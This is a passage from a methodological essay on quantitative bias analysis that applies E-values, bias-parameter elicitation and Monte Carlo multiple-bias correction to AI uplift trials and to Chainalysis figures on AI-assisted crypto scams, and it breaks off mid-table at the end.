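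Greenland has the opposite worry, that a low E-value can make a study look weaker than it is. For example, researchers who have adjusted for age and sex have already removed part of the confounding from anything closely related to those two variables. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, argue that both objections are right. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether a group of painkillers was associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. They treated 1.15, the risk ratio after adjusting for 14 confounders, as the truth, then removed the adjustments to see what would happen.

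Without adjustment, the risk ratio was 1.24, only about 7% too high, and the E-value was 1.79. The 14 confounders together had associations of at least 9.9 with painkiller use and 261 with the diagnoses. Anyone who compared these associations with the E-value would have expected confounding to account for the whole effect, but it barely changed the risk ratio. The extreme associations came from rare combinations of traits, which had little influence on the average.

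VanderWeele and colleagues accept that the E-value contains no information beyond the risk ratio itself. They compare it to a p-value, which analysts find useful even though they can often derive it from an estimate and its confidence interval. They add that an E-value's meaning depends on the outcome and on which confounders the researchers have already adjusted for. A large E-value is strong evidence only if those adjustments plausibly deal with much of the confounding. If researchers know of several strong unmeasured confounders, they should look for better data.

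By that standard, an E-value of 8.4 is weak evidence that AI caused the higher revenue. Chainalysis compared averages without adjusting for an operation's size, experience or other tools. VanderWeele and colleagues point out that an E-value of 2 may be better evidence when the outcome is death from any cause than when it is suicide, which has known risk factors with risk ratios of five or even ten. Scam revenue is more like suicide in this respect because it varies so much between operations.

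In practice, researchers often omit this context. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, reviewed 87 papers that reported E-values. Only 34 named a specific confounder that the study had not accounted for, and 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, agree that these are failings, but note that 52 of the 69 comparison papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They recommend naming the likely confounders, comparing the E-value with the associations found for traits the study measured, and reporting a second E-value for the confidence limit closest to no effect. This second E-value is 1 if the interval includes no effect. Burns Koven gives no confidence interval,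 so nobody can calculate the second E-value for the scam comparison.

### Comparisons over time and between trials

According to the same Chainalysis report, the average scam payment rose by a factor of 3.5, from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. AI improved over that year, but scammers' other tools and methods changed as well.

Phishing kits are one possible confounder. Chainalysis says that the average payment is about four times as large in scams that use them. If we take that figure at face value and suppose that kits' share of payments rose from 5% to 50%, the bias factor is (1 + 0.5 × 3) / (1 + 0.05 × 3) = 2.2. The remaining increase is a factor of 1.6, which still includes every other change between the two years. The report also describes a bribery scheme that exposed the data of nearly 70,000 customers of the crypto exchange Coinbase, which scammers then used to impersonate its staff.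 A breach like this can increase both the number of scams and the size of payments even if scammers don't use AI.

Such figures can turn into causal claims as people repeat them. Chainalysis reported that impersonation scams grew by 1,400% in 2025, and that all cryptocurrency scams together took at least $14 billion. OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's database of AI incidents, attributes both to AI-enabled impersonation. (According to its disclaimer, the database's contents are not official OECD views.) But the $14 billion also includes investment and romance scams, which remained the largest categories, and scams that used no AI.

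Comparisons between randomised trials need a different correction. As with transport bias, the traits that matter are those that change how much AI helps.

Suppose that a model doubles the success rate of people who have practised with AI and raises everyone else's by 10%, and that both groups succeed equally often without AI. If 20% of participants in one trial are practised, its risk ratio is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.1 = 1.28. If 80% are practised in a second trial of the same model, its risk ratio is 1.82. If the second trial had used a newer model that was no better, analysts might have credited the new model with the whole increase.

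Differences in tasks, training and the tools available to the control arm can mislead in the same way. The safest remedy is to test the old and new models in a single trial and randomise participants between them. If the old model is no longer available, researchers can at least reuse the earlier trial's tasks and recruitment methods, then compare people with similar experience.

### Heavy and light users in the same arm

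The Active Site trial randomised access to AI but not how much participants used it. The odds ratio of 1.39 for heavier users' success at cell culture (interval 0.71 to 2.73) is therefore observational, as is the odds ratio of 0.95 for uploading more images (interval 0.59 to 1.52).

Ability is an obvious candidate confounder. Hong and colleagues found that higher scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success at cell culture in the internet arm (odds ratio 1.95, interval 1.11 to 3.44). The association was similar but less certain in the AI arm (1.84, interval 0.94 to 3.62). If abler people also used AI more, some of the apparent benefit of heavy use would be due to ability, whereas if they used it less, the benefit would be understated.

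Before applying the formula, analysts need to convert the odds ratio to a risk ratio, because 69% of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* suggests taking the square root of the odds ratio when an outcome occurs in at least 15% of people, which gives a risk ratio of 1.18. Calculating it directly from the odds ratio and the 69% success rate gives about 1.11. The E-value is about 1.6 for the first risk ratio and 1.5 for the second, and the E-value for the confidence limit is 1.

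Fairly ordinary confounding could make the benefit of heavy use almost disappear or more than double. Suppose that more able participants make up 60% of heavy users and 40% of light users, and succeed 1.5 times as often as others. The bias factor is then 1.08, and correcting for it lowers the risk ratio from 1.11 to 1.02. Suppose instead that participants who struggle make up 60% of heavy users and 40% of light users, and succeed half as often as others. The bias factor is then 0.875, and the correction raises the risk ratio from 1.11 to 1.27.

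Success may also have affected how much participants used AI. Someone who finished cell culture early had more time for molecular cloning and may have used AI more as a result, because participants asked the models to analyse DNA sequences for that task. Analysts could avoid this problem by counting only use before each person's first success, but that would not correct for differences in ability. A better test would randomly assign people in the AI arm different limits on daily use or different amounts of training.

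### Reducing confounding by design

Researchers can check for confounding with a negative control. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* describes this as an exposure and an outcome with no known causal connection. If the two are associated in the data anyway, some bias is probably responsible, and it may affect the main comparison too.

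For the scam data, a good negative control would be each operation's revenue before it first paid an AI vendor, because a later purchase cannot have raised earlier revenue. If the operations that went on to buy AI were already earning three times as much as similar operations that never did, then most of the 4.45-fold difference existed before the purchase, and a rough corrected ratio would be 4.45 / 3 = 1.5. Chainalysis's payment records might allow this check, although an operation may have bought AI earlier in a way that the records don't show. Its phishing-kit comparison is a much weaker control, because the kits presumably do help scammers.

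Researchers could also compare each operation before and after its first purchase of AI tools. Stable traits, such as its founders' skill, then cancel out, but anything that changes at the same time as the purchase can still confound the result. *Applying two approaches to detect unmeasured confounding due to time-varying variables* examines this problem in a study design that compares the same people's risk of heart inflammation in different periods around a COVID-19 vaccination. In one scenario, a confounder that was more common in the period after vaccination could explain away a rate ratio of 3 only if it raised the risk in that period more than sevenfold. A confounder that strong is easier to imagine for scams, since an operation might buy AI tools in the same month that it moves into a larger compound and hires hundreds of people.

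Staggered product releases offer a comparison that criminals have less control over. Suppose a company releases a voice-cloning tool in some countries six months earlier than in others. During those six months, reported losses to voice scams rise from $40 to $60 per 100 people in the early countries, and from $50 to $65 in the late ones. A before-and-after comparison in the early countries gives a ratio of 1.5. But losses also rise by a factor of 1.3 where the tool is not yet available, so the estimated effect of the release is 1.5 / 1.3 = 1.15.

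This estimate assumes that losses would have grown by the same factor in both groups of countries without the release. Researchers can test that assumption on earlier years but can't prove it. The company may have chosen the early countries because technology was spreading fastest there. Scammers in one country also often target victims in another. If scammers in the late countries found a way to use the tool, the estimate would probably be too low.

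After removing longer-term trends and seasonal patterns, Chainalysis found that payments to "pig butchering" scams, in which criminals build a relationship with victims before persuading them to invest, fall during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday. It takes this as evidence that people in East and Southeast Asia play an important part in these scams. The inference is fairly convincing because few other causes would follow that calendar. Unplanned outages of AI services could provide a similar test of whether scammers depend on AI. If scam activity repeatedly fell when a service went down and recovered when it came back, an operation's size or experience could not explain the pattern, since neither changes within hours. An outage that left activity unchanged would be harder to interpret, because scammers might have switched to another model.

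## Choosing values for the bias parameters

The corrections for contamination, grading error, selection and confounding depend on the values chosen for their bias parameters. To choose these values, Lash and colleagues would look first for validation data from inside the study, then for validation studies elsewhere, and use expert judgement when neither exists. Uplift trials have so far collected little validation data, so many of the values have to come from expert judgement.

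### Validation inside the study

Suppose a trial records success rates of 30% with AI and 15% without, and the researchers add 50 plans they know to be faulty to the grading. The graders pass three of them. The false-positive rate is then about 6%, but with so few plans it could plausibly be from 2% to 16%. If the rate is the same in both arms, the corrected risk ratio is 2.2 at 2% and 2.7 at 6%. At 16% the correction fails, because false passes alone would exceed the controls' recorded successes. With 500 faulty plans and 30 false passes, the plausible range narrows to 4.2% to 8.4%, and the corrected risk ratio is between 2.4 and 3.3.

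Lash and colleagues recommend devoting a substantial share of a study's resources to validation, even if that means a smaller main sample. They also warn that validation data have their own biases, since people who agree to answer extra questions may differ from those who refuse.

Participants may not admit to forbidden AI use in a survey. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest an amnesty period after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. In Active Site's exit survey, four of the 76 controls admitted using AI and seven gave no answer. If those seven resembled the others, about 6% of controls used AI. If all seven had used AI, the figure is 14%, and some of those who denied it may have been lying.

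Device logs can't rule out chatbot use in the control arm, because participants had the study's laptops only during sessions and could have used a chatbot at home. The logs are more informative about the AI arm, where Hong and colleagues found that total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process).

| Bias | Parameter | Data that would inform it | What trials have collected |
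|---|---|---|---|
| Grading error | Sensitivity and specificity in each arm | Regrading of work of known quality | Active Site used machines and blinded staff, which reduces error but doesn't measure it |
| Contamination | Share of controls who used AI | Amnesty survey, device logs | Active Site ran an exit survey |
| Partial benefit to those controls | Fraction of AI's full benefit they gained | What they asked, when and how often | Active Site asked how often |
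| Dropout | Success rate of leavers if they had stayed | Exit interviews, progress before leaving | Active Site tracked progress through 22 steps |
| Withheld tasks | Share withheld, and AI's effect on them | A full list of tasks, made before the trial | METR knows how many developers withheld tasks, but not how many tasks |
| Little practice with AI | Extra benefit to practised users | Randomly assigned amounts of training | Active Site measured experience but gave everyone the same training |
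| Unrepresentative participants | Change in AI's effect with a trait, and the gap in that trait | Varied participants, profiles of real offenders | Active Site measured experience and reasoning, but has no data on motive or money |

### Evidence from other studies

Greenland considers it safer to borrow sensitivity and specificity from another study than to borrow the overall factor by which measurement error distorted that study's result, because that factor also depends on how common the thing being measured is. In the earlier example of graders who favoured fluent prose, the same error rates produced a false risk ratio of 1.4 when 20% of plans worked and 2.1 when 5% did.

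Greenland adds that a 95% confidence interval from another study is too narrow to use as a 95% range for a new one, because it doesn't account for differences between the studies. An analyst could treat it as an 80% range instead, which makes the standard deviation about 50% larger.

*Quantitative bias analysis in practice* describes benchmarking, in which analysts use the associations of measured traits as a guide to how strong an unmeasured confounder might be. For instance, in the Active Site trial's comparison of heavy and light AI users, nonverbal reasoning could serve as a benchmark for an unmeasured trait such as patience. This gives a rough idea of how strong such associations typically are, but patience could still be a stronger confounder than nonverbal reasoning.

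A cruder approach is to choose the values by study design alone. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. This scheme would give full weight to a randomised uplift trial even if a third of the controls secretly used AI.

### Turning a judgement into a distribution

Suppose an analyst thinks that graders' sensitivity lies between 0.60 and 0.95 and is most likely 0.85. A uniform distribution treats every value in that range as equally probable, giving a 29% chance that sensitivity is below 0.70. A triangular distribution, which peaks at 0.85 and falls in a straight line to zero at each end, reduces that chance to 11%. A trapezoidal distribution is flat across the middle of the range, which suits an analyst who cannot pick a single most likely value.

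A beta distribution is a smooth curve between 0 and 1 that works well with counts. Graders rejected 47 faulty plans and passed three. If every specificity seemed equally plausible beforehand, the beta distribution for specificity has parameters 48 and 4, one more than each count. The earlier range of 2% to 16% for the share of faulty plans that graders pass came from this distribution.

A normal distribution on the log scale is convenient for a parameter that multiplies the result. For a share, the equivalent is a normal distribution on the logit (log-odds) scale. Lash and colleagues give the example of an expert who bets that a false-positive rate lies between 5% and 20%. Those limits have logits of −2.94 and −1.39, and their midpoint converts back to a rate of 10%. A 95% range is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so dividing the distance between the logits by 3.92 gives a standard deviation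 of 0.40.

Lash and colleagues dislike the uniform distribution because it makes values just inside its limits as likely as those in the middle, and values just outside impossible. But the width of a distribution usually deserves more thought than its shape. The one published comparison they know of found that different shapes with the same centre and spread gave similar results.

If the bounds are too narrow, the analysis can seem to have dealt with the bias when it hasn't. In the invented trial with success rates of 30% and 15%, an analyst who allows contamination of only 4% to 6% will get risk ratios between 2.09 and 2.14. If a quarter of the controls used AI, the true ratio is 3.0, and running more simulations with the same bounds will not bring the estimates close to it.

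Trying several distributions helps only if they differ enough. In a study of maternal deaths, Gerdts and Ahern compared narrow, medium and wide versions of each distribution in 21 scenarios. With both biases corrected, the median share of deaths due to abortion stayed close to 31% throughout. However, the three versions differed only in the width of the distribution's flat top. All three allowed the chance that a hospital study captured an abortion-related death to range from 20% to 78%, so the comparison did not test what would happen if those limits were wrong.

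### Why the two arms' parameters should be correlated

The same graders usually mark both arms. If they are more lenient than expected with one arm, they are probably more lenient with the other too. Drawing the two error rates independently ignores this, and will often combine very strict grading in one arm with very lax grading in the other.

Suppose that graders in the invented trial pass every working plan and between 2% and 10% of faulty ones. If they pass the same share of faulty plans in both arms, the corrected risk ratio is between 2.2 and 4.0. If that share can differ between arms within the 2% to 10% range, the ratio is between 1.7 and 5.1.

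An analyst can produce correlated values by giving each arm a mixture of a shared random draw and one of its own:

logit of the arm's error rate = mean + SD × (√ρ × shared draw + √(1 − ρ) × own draw),

where both draws come from a standard normal distribution and ρ is the correlation. With a standard deviation of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.8, the odds of a false pass in one arm will usually be within a factor of 1.6 of those in the other. With no correlation, that factor is 3.

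The two arms' error rates can be correlated without being equal. If graders probably favour fluent answers, the mean false-positive rate should be higher for the AI arm. Sensitivity and specificity can also be related to each other. Greenland notes that stricter criteria raise specificity and lower sensitivity, while a better measuring method can raise both.

### Structured elicitation

When experts have to supply the values, it helps to ask them about one bias at a time. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) sets out a procedure for this. The team writes down its target question, then a short protocol for an idealised version of the study. Internal biases, such as dropout, are differences between the real study and the idealised one, and external biases, such as unrepresentative participants, are differences between the idealised study and the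 target question.

One assessor fills in a checklist of possible flaws, and the group meets to clear up misunderstandings. Each assessor then works alone. For a bias that could create an apparent effect, the assessor considers what result it might produce if the treatment did not work. For a bias that enlarges or shrinks a real effect, the assessor estimates the proportional change.

The assessor gives a 67% range for the bias, one that they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. Turner and colleagues chose 67% because people tend to judge such ranges better than ranges they must be nearly certain about. Suppose an assessor thinks that participants' expectations multiplied an uplift trial's risk ratio by between 0.95 and 1.20. On the log scale, the midpoint of that range becomes the mean of the bias distribution (0.066), and half its width becomes the standard deviation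 (0.117). The assessor should see the implied 95% range, 0.85 to 1.34, and have the chance to revise it.

Turner and colleagues think four or five assessors are enough. Each study took an assessor about two hours, including preparation, and the checklist took one person at least three more hours. *Objectively Measured Physical Activity and Fat Mass in Children* used separate panels, with six quantitatively trained assessors for internal biases and five subject experts for external ones. An uplift trial could divide the work the same way, because a statistician who understands dropout may know little about how fraudsters or virologists work.

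*Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions* (Watson, Chen and colleagues, 2017) applied Turner's method to the question of whether the United Kingdom should stockpile antiviral drugs for an influenza pandemic. No randomised trial had shown whether the drugs prevent deaths in a pandemic. A pooled analysis of hospital patients suggested that they did, with a risk ratio for death of 0.83 (interval 0.71 to 0.94), but doctors had not assigned the drugs at random.

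Five reviewers independently completed a bias questionnaire on that analysis. Their main concerns were the lack of randomisation, loss of patients from the data, and the possibility that hospitals with favourable results were more willing to share them. They disagreed about the overall effect of these biases, but their median judgement was that the analysis overstated the benefit. The adjusted risk ratio was 0.89, with an interval of 0.71 to 1.07.

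The adjusted interval includes the possibility of no benefit, but buying the stockpile still had an expected net benefit of £444 million in the model. The purchase had a 77% chance of losing money, usually because no pandemic occurred, but a severe pandemic would kill so many people that even a modestly effective drug was worth having. The adjustment could have changed the decision under other assumptions. For example, if only half of hospital patients received the drugs, the stockpile would be worthwhile at a risk ratio below about 0.88, a threshold that the original estimate meets but the adjusted one does not.

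The reviewers were independent of the hospital analysis, but all five co-wrote the stockpiling study, and three of their co-authors on it had worked on the hospital analysis. The scores may still be right, but outside reviewers would have made them more persuasive.

### How well experts predicted the Active Site trial

Before the Active Site results came in, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast how many participants would complete the core tasks.

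| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12.0% | 6.6% |
| With AI | 27.0% | 5.2% |

Chance could explain the miss for the internet arm. If the true rate were 12%, a trial of this size would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. Chance cannot explain the miss for the AI arm, where a true rate of 27% would produce four or fewer successes about once in a million trials.

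The forecasters' implied risk ratio of 2.25 is harder to reject because it lies within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. They clearly misjudged how hard the work would be for novices using AI, but the trial was too small to show that they were wrong about the ratio. Not every prediction was too optimistic, since Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult and more than half of the controls managed it.

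These were forecasts of success, and experts may be better at judging a familiar bias such as dropout. But some bias parameters are similar forecasts, such as how many dropouts would have succeeded had they stayed. With a standard deviation of 0.40 on the logit scale, as in the false-positive example, a forecast of 27% would have had a 95% range of 14% to 45%. The standard deviation would have needed to be more than twice as large for the range to include 5.2%.

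Lash and colleagues expect this kind of overconfidence. They add that experts may read the literature selectively, overrate their own studies and lean towards the answer they want. Lash and colleagues therefore advise analysts to read the underlying studies as well as asking experts. This advice is relevant to uplift research, where many of the best-informed people run the trials or work for the companies whose models are under test.

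### The objection that the parameters are arbitrary

Mathematically, an analyst who is free to choose any values for the bias parameters can get any answer. Greenland shows that if there is no limit on the strength of an unmeasured confounder, some amount of confounding could turn any possible true effect into the observed result. A company that wants to release a model could pick values that reduce the estimated uplift to zero, and a campaigner against the release could pick values that triple it.

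As Greenland points out, an analyst who makes no correction has still chosen values for the bias parameters. In an uplift trial, these are contamination of exactly 0%, sensitivity and specificity of exactly 100%, and dropouts who differ between arms only by chance. Such certainty is hard to justify. An analyst who shows results for a grid of fixed values still has to choose where the grid ends.

Turner and colleagues make a similar argument about discarding weak studies. In their example, a British appraisal of a treatment for pregnant women found 11 relevant studies but based its main conclusion on the two it considered most relevant, without adjusting their results for bias. That gives the other nine studies no weight and assumes that these two have no bias, which is a stronger judgement than any range Turner's assessors drew.

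Bias parameters also describe real things, so readers can check them against evidence. An analyst who claims that AI truly doubled success at cell culture, and that contamination hid the effect, would have to argue that about 61% of Active Site's controls gained AI's full benefit. Readers can compare that figure with the exit survey and reject it. They can't do the same with a remark that "contamination may have affected the results", because it doesn't say by how much. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, urges researchers to replace such remarks with numbers because people reason poorly about uncertainty.

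Zero is a poor value for most biases, but that doesn't make the analyst's value a good one. People also reason poorly when they choose distributions. Using zero has the advantage that everyone gets the same interval from the same data, so nobody can adjust it to suit an employer. When there is almost no data on a parameter, such as the difference between students and determined attackers, the corrected estimate may mostly reflect the analyst's opinion.

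### Limiting the analyst's freedom

Researchers can make it harder to choose values that favor a preferred conclusion by fixing the distributions before they know the results. Active Site registered its statistical analysis plan before anyone unblinded the data, and such a plan could include the distributions for the bias parameters. If a distribution depends on data collected later, such as the number of control participants who admit to using AI, the plan can specify how to derive the distribution from those data.

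Assessors should give their ranges before they see calculations such as how much contamination would hide a doubling. These calculations are useful, but Lash and colleagues warn that knowing the answer may change how plausible that amount seems. Turner and colleagues also want assessors to judge external biases without seeing the study's results, which is feasible because assessors need only the idealised protocol.

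For politically sensitive decisions, Turner and colleagues suggest that the interested parties approve the assessors in advance. An AI company and its critics could each nominate some of the assessors, and the analysts would then publish a separate result for each one. In the example of the treatment for pregnant women, the four assessors' adjusted odds ratios were 0.25, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31, and every interval excluded 1 (no effect), so all four assessors' judgments led to the same conclusion. But all four had co-written the paper, and a more varied group might have disagreed more.

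A pooled result alone can hide disagreement among assessors. Turner's method takes the median of their adjusted estimates and the median of their standard errors. Suppose three assessors think that a bias multiplied the risk ratio by about 0.74, 1.0 and 1.35, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale. Taking medians gives a factor of 1.0 with a 95% range of 0.82 to 1.22, which excludes the best guesses of two of the three. Turner and colleagues recommend showing separate results when opinions truly diverge. Greenland would go further and give readers a spreadsheet where they can enter their own distributions, in principle without needing access to the participants' data.

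## Combining several biases in one estimate

A result can look robust to one bias and still be wrong because of others. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* reanalyses data that linked coffee drinking to cancer. The link remained under different assumptions about selection bias, but later research never replicated it. One possible explanation is that the original study had several biases and the reanalysis corrected for only one.

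### The Monte Carlo algorithm

The most common way to correct for several biases together is Monte Carlo simulation, which has six steps.

1. Draw a random value for every bias parameter from its distribution. If two parameters are related, draw them so that they are correlated.
2. Correct the data for the bias that arose last. In an uplift trial, this is usually grading error.
3. Take the corrected data and correct them for the bias that arose before that one. Continue back to the earliest bias, which in most trials is the difference between the people who volunteered and the people of concern.
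4. Calculate the effect from the fully corrected data, and add a random draw for chance error. Its standard error should come from the corrected data, because many corrections make an estimate less precise.
5. Store the result and repeat the first four steps many thousands of times.
6. Sort the stored results. The median is the corrected estimate, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% simulation interval.

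An analyst corrects the biases in the reverse of the order they occurred, because each bias acts on data already affected by the earlier ones. Graders see only the work of people who volunteered and stayed, so the analyst has to correct the grading errors among those people before estimating how anyone else would have done.

Gerdts and Ahern use the opposite order in their study of maternal deaths, where a hospital attributed 52 of 253 deaths to abortion. Suppose the hospital saw 40% of abortion-related deaths and 75% of other maternal deaths, and its records had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. All four values are within the ranges they considered. Correcting the records first and the selection second gives an estimate of 35% for the true share of maternal deaths related to abortion. Correcting the selection first gives 40%, which is wrong if the hospital's errors occurred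 only among the deaths it saw.

The formula for recording errors has a separate problem. It calculates the share a hospital with those error rates would record, when it should work back from the recorded share to the true one. With the same four values, the formula gives 28%. The published result of about 31% is therefore probably too low, even if all the distributions behind it are right.

Running the calculation forwards reveals both mistakes. If abortion caused 35% of all maternal deaths, a hospital with these characteristics that saw 253 deaths would attribute 52 of them to abortion, as this one did. The other two answers do not reproduce that count. When the order in which biases arose is unclear, Gerlach-Wood and colleagues advise trying different orders to see whether the conclusion changes.

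### A worked example on the cell culture task

In the Active Site trial, 53 of 77 people with AI and 42 of 76 without it succeeded at cell culture. The odds ratio is (53/24) / (42/34) = 1.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 3.46. Its natural logarithm is 0.581, with a standard error of 0.337.

The simplest multiple-bias analysis represents each bias as a correction added to the log odds ratio. A positive correction means the trial understated AI's effect. The distributions below are illustrative assumptions rather than estimates from an expert panel, and a real analysis would need a justification for each one.

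| Bias | Mean correction | Standard deviation | Factor applied to the odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.98 to 1.15 |
| Dropout | 0 | 0.20 | 0.68 to 1.48 |
| Participants' expectations | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.74 to 1.10 |
| Transport to motivated, better-trained users | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.56 to 2.68 |

The mean for contamination is roughly the correction that would apply if eight of the 76 controls had gained AI's full benefit, twice the number who admitted using it. The upper end of the range corresponds to about a fifth of the controls gaining that benefit. About 7% of draws from this normal distribution are negative, even though contamination should not exaggerate a positive effect, but this flaw is too small to matter here.

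Under the dropout distribution, the trial is as likely to have understated the effect as overstated it. The expectations distribution is based on the assumption that controls disappointed at not having AI probably tried a little less hard. For transport, the standard deviation of 0.40 is about how much Hong and colleagues estimated AI's log odds ratio changes with one standard deviation of biology experience. The mean of 0.20 reflects a guess that determined, practised users would get more out of AI than students did, but 31% of draws are negative, meaning they would get less.

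In one pass through the algorithm, the computer might draw 0.09 for contamination, −0.15 for dropout, −0.05 for expectations and 0.20 for chance error. Leaving out transport for now, the corrected log odds ratio is 0.581 + 0.09 − 0.15 − 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.671, which is an odds ratio of 1.96. The next pass might give an odds ratio of 1.26. After 100,000 passes, the results form a smooth distribution.

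This example doesn't actually need a simulation. When the corrections are independent, normally distributed and simply added, their means add up and so do their variances (the squares of their standard deviations). For the three biases within the trial,

corrected log odds ratio = 0.581 + 0.06 + 0 − 0.10 = 0.541

standard error = √(0.337² + 0.04² + 0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.407.

Converting back from the log scale gives an odds ratio of 1.72, with an interval of 0.77 to 3.81 (1.96 standard errors either way). Here is how the result changes as each correction is added.

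| Sources of error included | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Upper limit / lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 1.79 | 0.92 to 3.46 | 3.8 |
| Chance and contamination | 1.90 | 0.98 to 3.69 | 3.8 |
| The above and dropout | 1.90 | 0.88 to 4.11 | 4.7 |
| The above and expectations | 1.72 | 0.77 to 3.81 | 4.9 |
| The above and transport | 2.10 | 0.69 to 6.42 | 9.4 |

The following lines in R, a free programming language for statistics, reproduce the last row by simulation, apart from small random differences.

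```
n <- 100000
log_or <- 0.581 + rnorm(n, 0, 0.337) +  # estimate and chance error
  rnorm(n, 0.06, 0.04) +                # contamination
  rnorm(n, 0, 0.20) +                   # dropout
  rnorm(n, -0.10, 0.10) +               # expectations
  rnorm(n, 0.20, 0.40)                  # transport
exp(quantile(log_or, c(0.5, 0.025, 0.975)))
```

The simulation is needed when a distribution is lopsided or when the corrections act on counts, as the formulas for grading error and contamination do. The order of correction also matters when the corrections act on counts, whereas it makes no difference here because they are only added.

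These intervals assume that the biases are independent. But disappointed controls may both try less hard and leave more often. If so, the two biases would exaggerate AI's effect together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the corrections for dropout and expectations, the interval for the three biases within the trial widens slightly, from 0.77–3.81 to 0.74–3.99.

An odds ratio of 6.42 corresponds to a much smaller risk ratio here, because 55% of controls succeeded without AI. Even certain success with AI would give a risk ratio of only 1.8. If the 55% also applies to the people of concern, the final result converts to a risk ratio of 1.31, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.61. For a task that only 10% of people could do without AI, the same odds ratios would convert to a risk ratio of 1.9, with an interval of 0.7 to 4.2. This second conversion assumes that the odds ratio would stay the same on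 a harder task, which the cell culture data don't show.

### Why the change of population matters most

The three biases within the trial widen the interval by only about a fifth on the log scale. Standard deviations combine through their squares, so a small one adds almost nothing to a large one. For example, contamination has a standard deviation of 0.04 and raises the standard error from 0.337 to 0.340. Dropout accounts for more than three quarters of the variance that the three biases add.

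Transport alone adds more variance than chance does (0.16 compared with 0.114). With all four corrections, the total variance is 2.9 times the variance from chance alone. When Turner and colleagues adjusted the studies of a treatment for pregnant women, the variance of the combined estimate also almost tripled, and the estimate moved about 10% further from no effect.

It helps to report the result both with and without the transport correction. Readers interested in what AI did for novices like those in the trial can use the interval without it, 0.77 to 3.81. Readers worried about determined attackers need the wider, corrected interval, and can see that most of the extra width comes from a single assumption about how attackers differ from students.

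The loss of information can also be expressed as a reduction in sample size. An unbiased trial of about 105 people, instead of 153, would give an interval as wide as the one that accounts for the three biases within the trial. With transport included, the equivalent size is about 54.

Recruiting more students would do little to recover that information. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the confidence interval would shrink to between 1.45 and 2.20, which would look like firm evidence of uplift. The interval with all four corrections would still run from 0.83 to 5.29, and even an infinitely large trial would narrow it only to between 0.85 and 5.17. Halving the standard deviation for transport would narrow it slightly more, to between 0.86 and 5.10, with no extra participants. If these assumptions are roughly right, funding for the next trial should go to recruiting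 more varied participants, or to randomly assigning different amounts of training, before it goes to a larger sample.

Greenland reached a similar conclusion in 2005 about research on magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia. He reanalysed pooled data from many case–control studies, which had compared the exposure of children with leukaemia to that of other children. He built separate models for uncontrolled confounding, non-response and errors in measuring exposure, and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation. His analysis showed that conventional studies done after the early 1990s had added less and less, because more studies of the same design could reduce the random error but not the uncertainty about the biases they shared. The conventional approach misses this because it treats each new study as a further gain in precision.

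### How one different distribution changes the answer

Each row below changes one assumption in the worked example and keeps the rest.

| Change | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | 0.69 to 6.42 |
| Attackers probably benefit less than students (transport mean −0.20) | 1.41 | 0.46 to 4.30 |
| Twice as much uncertainty about attackers (transport SD 0.80) | 2.10 | 0.36 to 12.2 |
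| Expectations count as part of AI's effect (no correction) | 2.32 | 0.77 to 6.97 |
| Dropouts would have matched regular attenders (dropout mean 0.27) | 2.75 | 0.90 to 8.41 |

The sign of the transport correction is hard to settle. In the trial, people with more experience of AI seemed to gain less from having it, although the estimate was very uncertain. An analyst who took that finding seriously could defend a mean of −0.20 about as well as 0.20. A mean of −0.20 would put the corrected odds ratio below the trial's 1.79 instead of above it.

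The last row shows that the size of a correction can depend on the scale. If the dropouts would have matched regular attenders in their own arm, the risk ratio barely changes, but the odds ratio rises from 1.79 to 2.33, because odds grow quickly as success becomes common. An analyst who concluded from the risk ratio that dropout was harmless, and so gave the dropout bias a mean of zero on the log-odds scale, would miss this increase.

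Without the transport correction, this change to dropout gives an odds ratio of 2.25 with an interval of 1.01 to 4.99. The original confidence interval included 1 (no effect), and the bias-adjusted one just excludes it, so a bias analysis doesn't always weaken a finding. This result is fragile, because adding the dropouts' assumed successes to the counts also raises the standard error for chance from 0.337 to 0.372, which reduces the lower limit to 0.96. The shortcut of adding corrections to the log odds ratio leaves out this increase, which is why the fourth step of the algorithm calculates the standard error from the corrected data.

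### Joint corrections in practice

*Application of Probabilistic Multiple-Bias Analyses to a Cohort- and a Case-Control Study* examines the association between Pandemrix, a vaccine used in the 2009 influenza pandemic, and narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. In a Finnish study of children, the original rate ratio was 13.78 (interval 5.72 to 28.11). Correcting for all the biases reduced it to 6.06 (interval 2.49 to 15.1).

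The adjusted estimate is less precise, even though the distance between its limits fell from 22 to 13. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit rose from 4.9 to 6.1, and this is the better guide to precision when the estimate is itself a ratio. The adjusted estimate is still strong evidence of an association, since even the lower limit corresponds to a rate more than double that in the comparison group.

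The analysis also reports what each correction did separately.

| Bias corrected in the Finnish study | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (the simulation's own starting point) | 12.67 | 5.73 to 28.17 |
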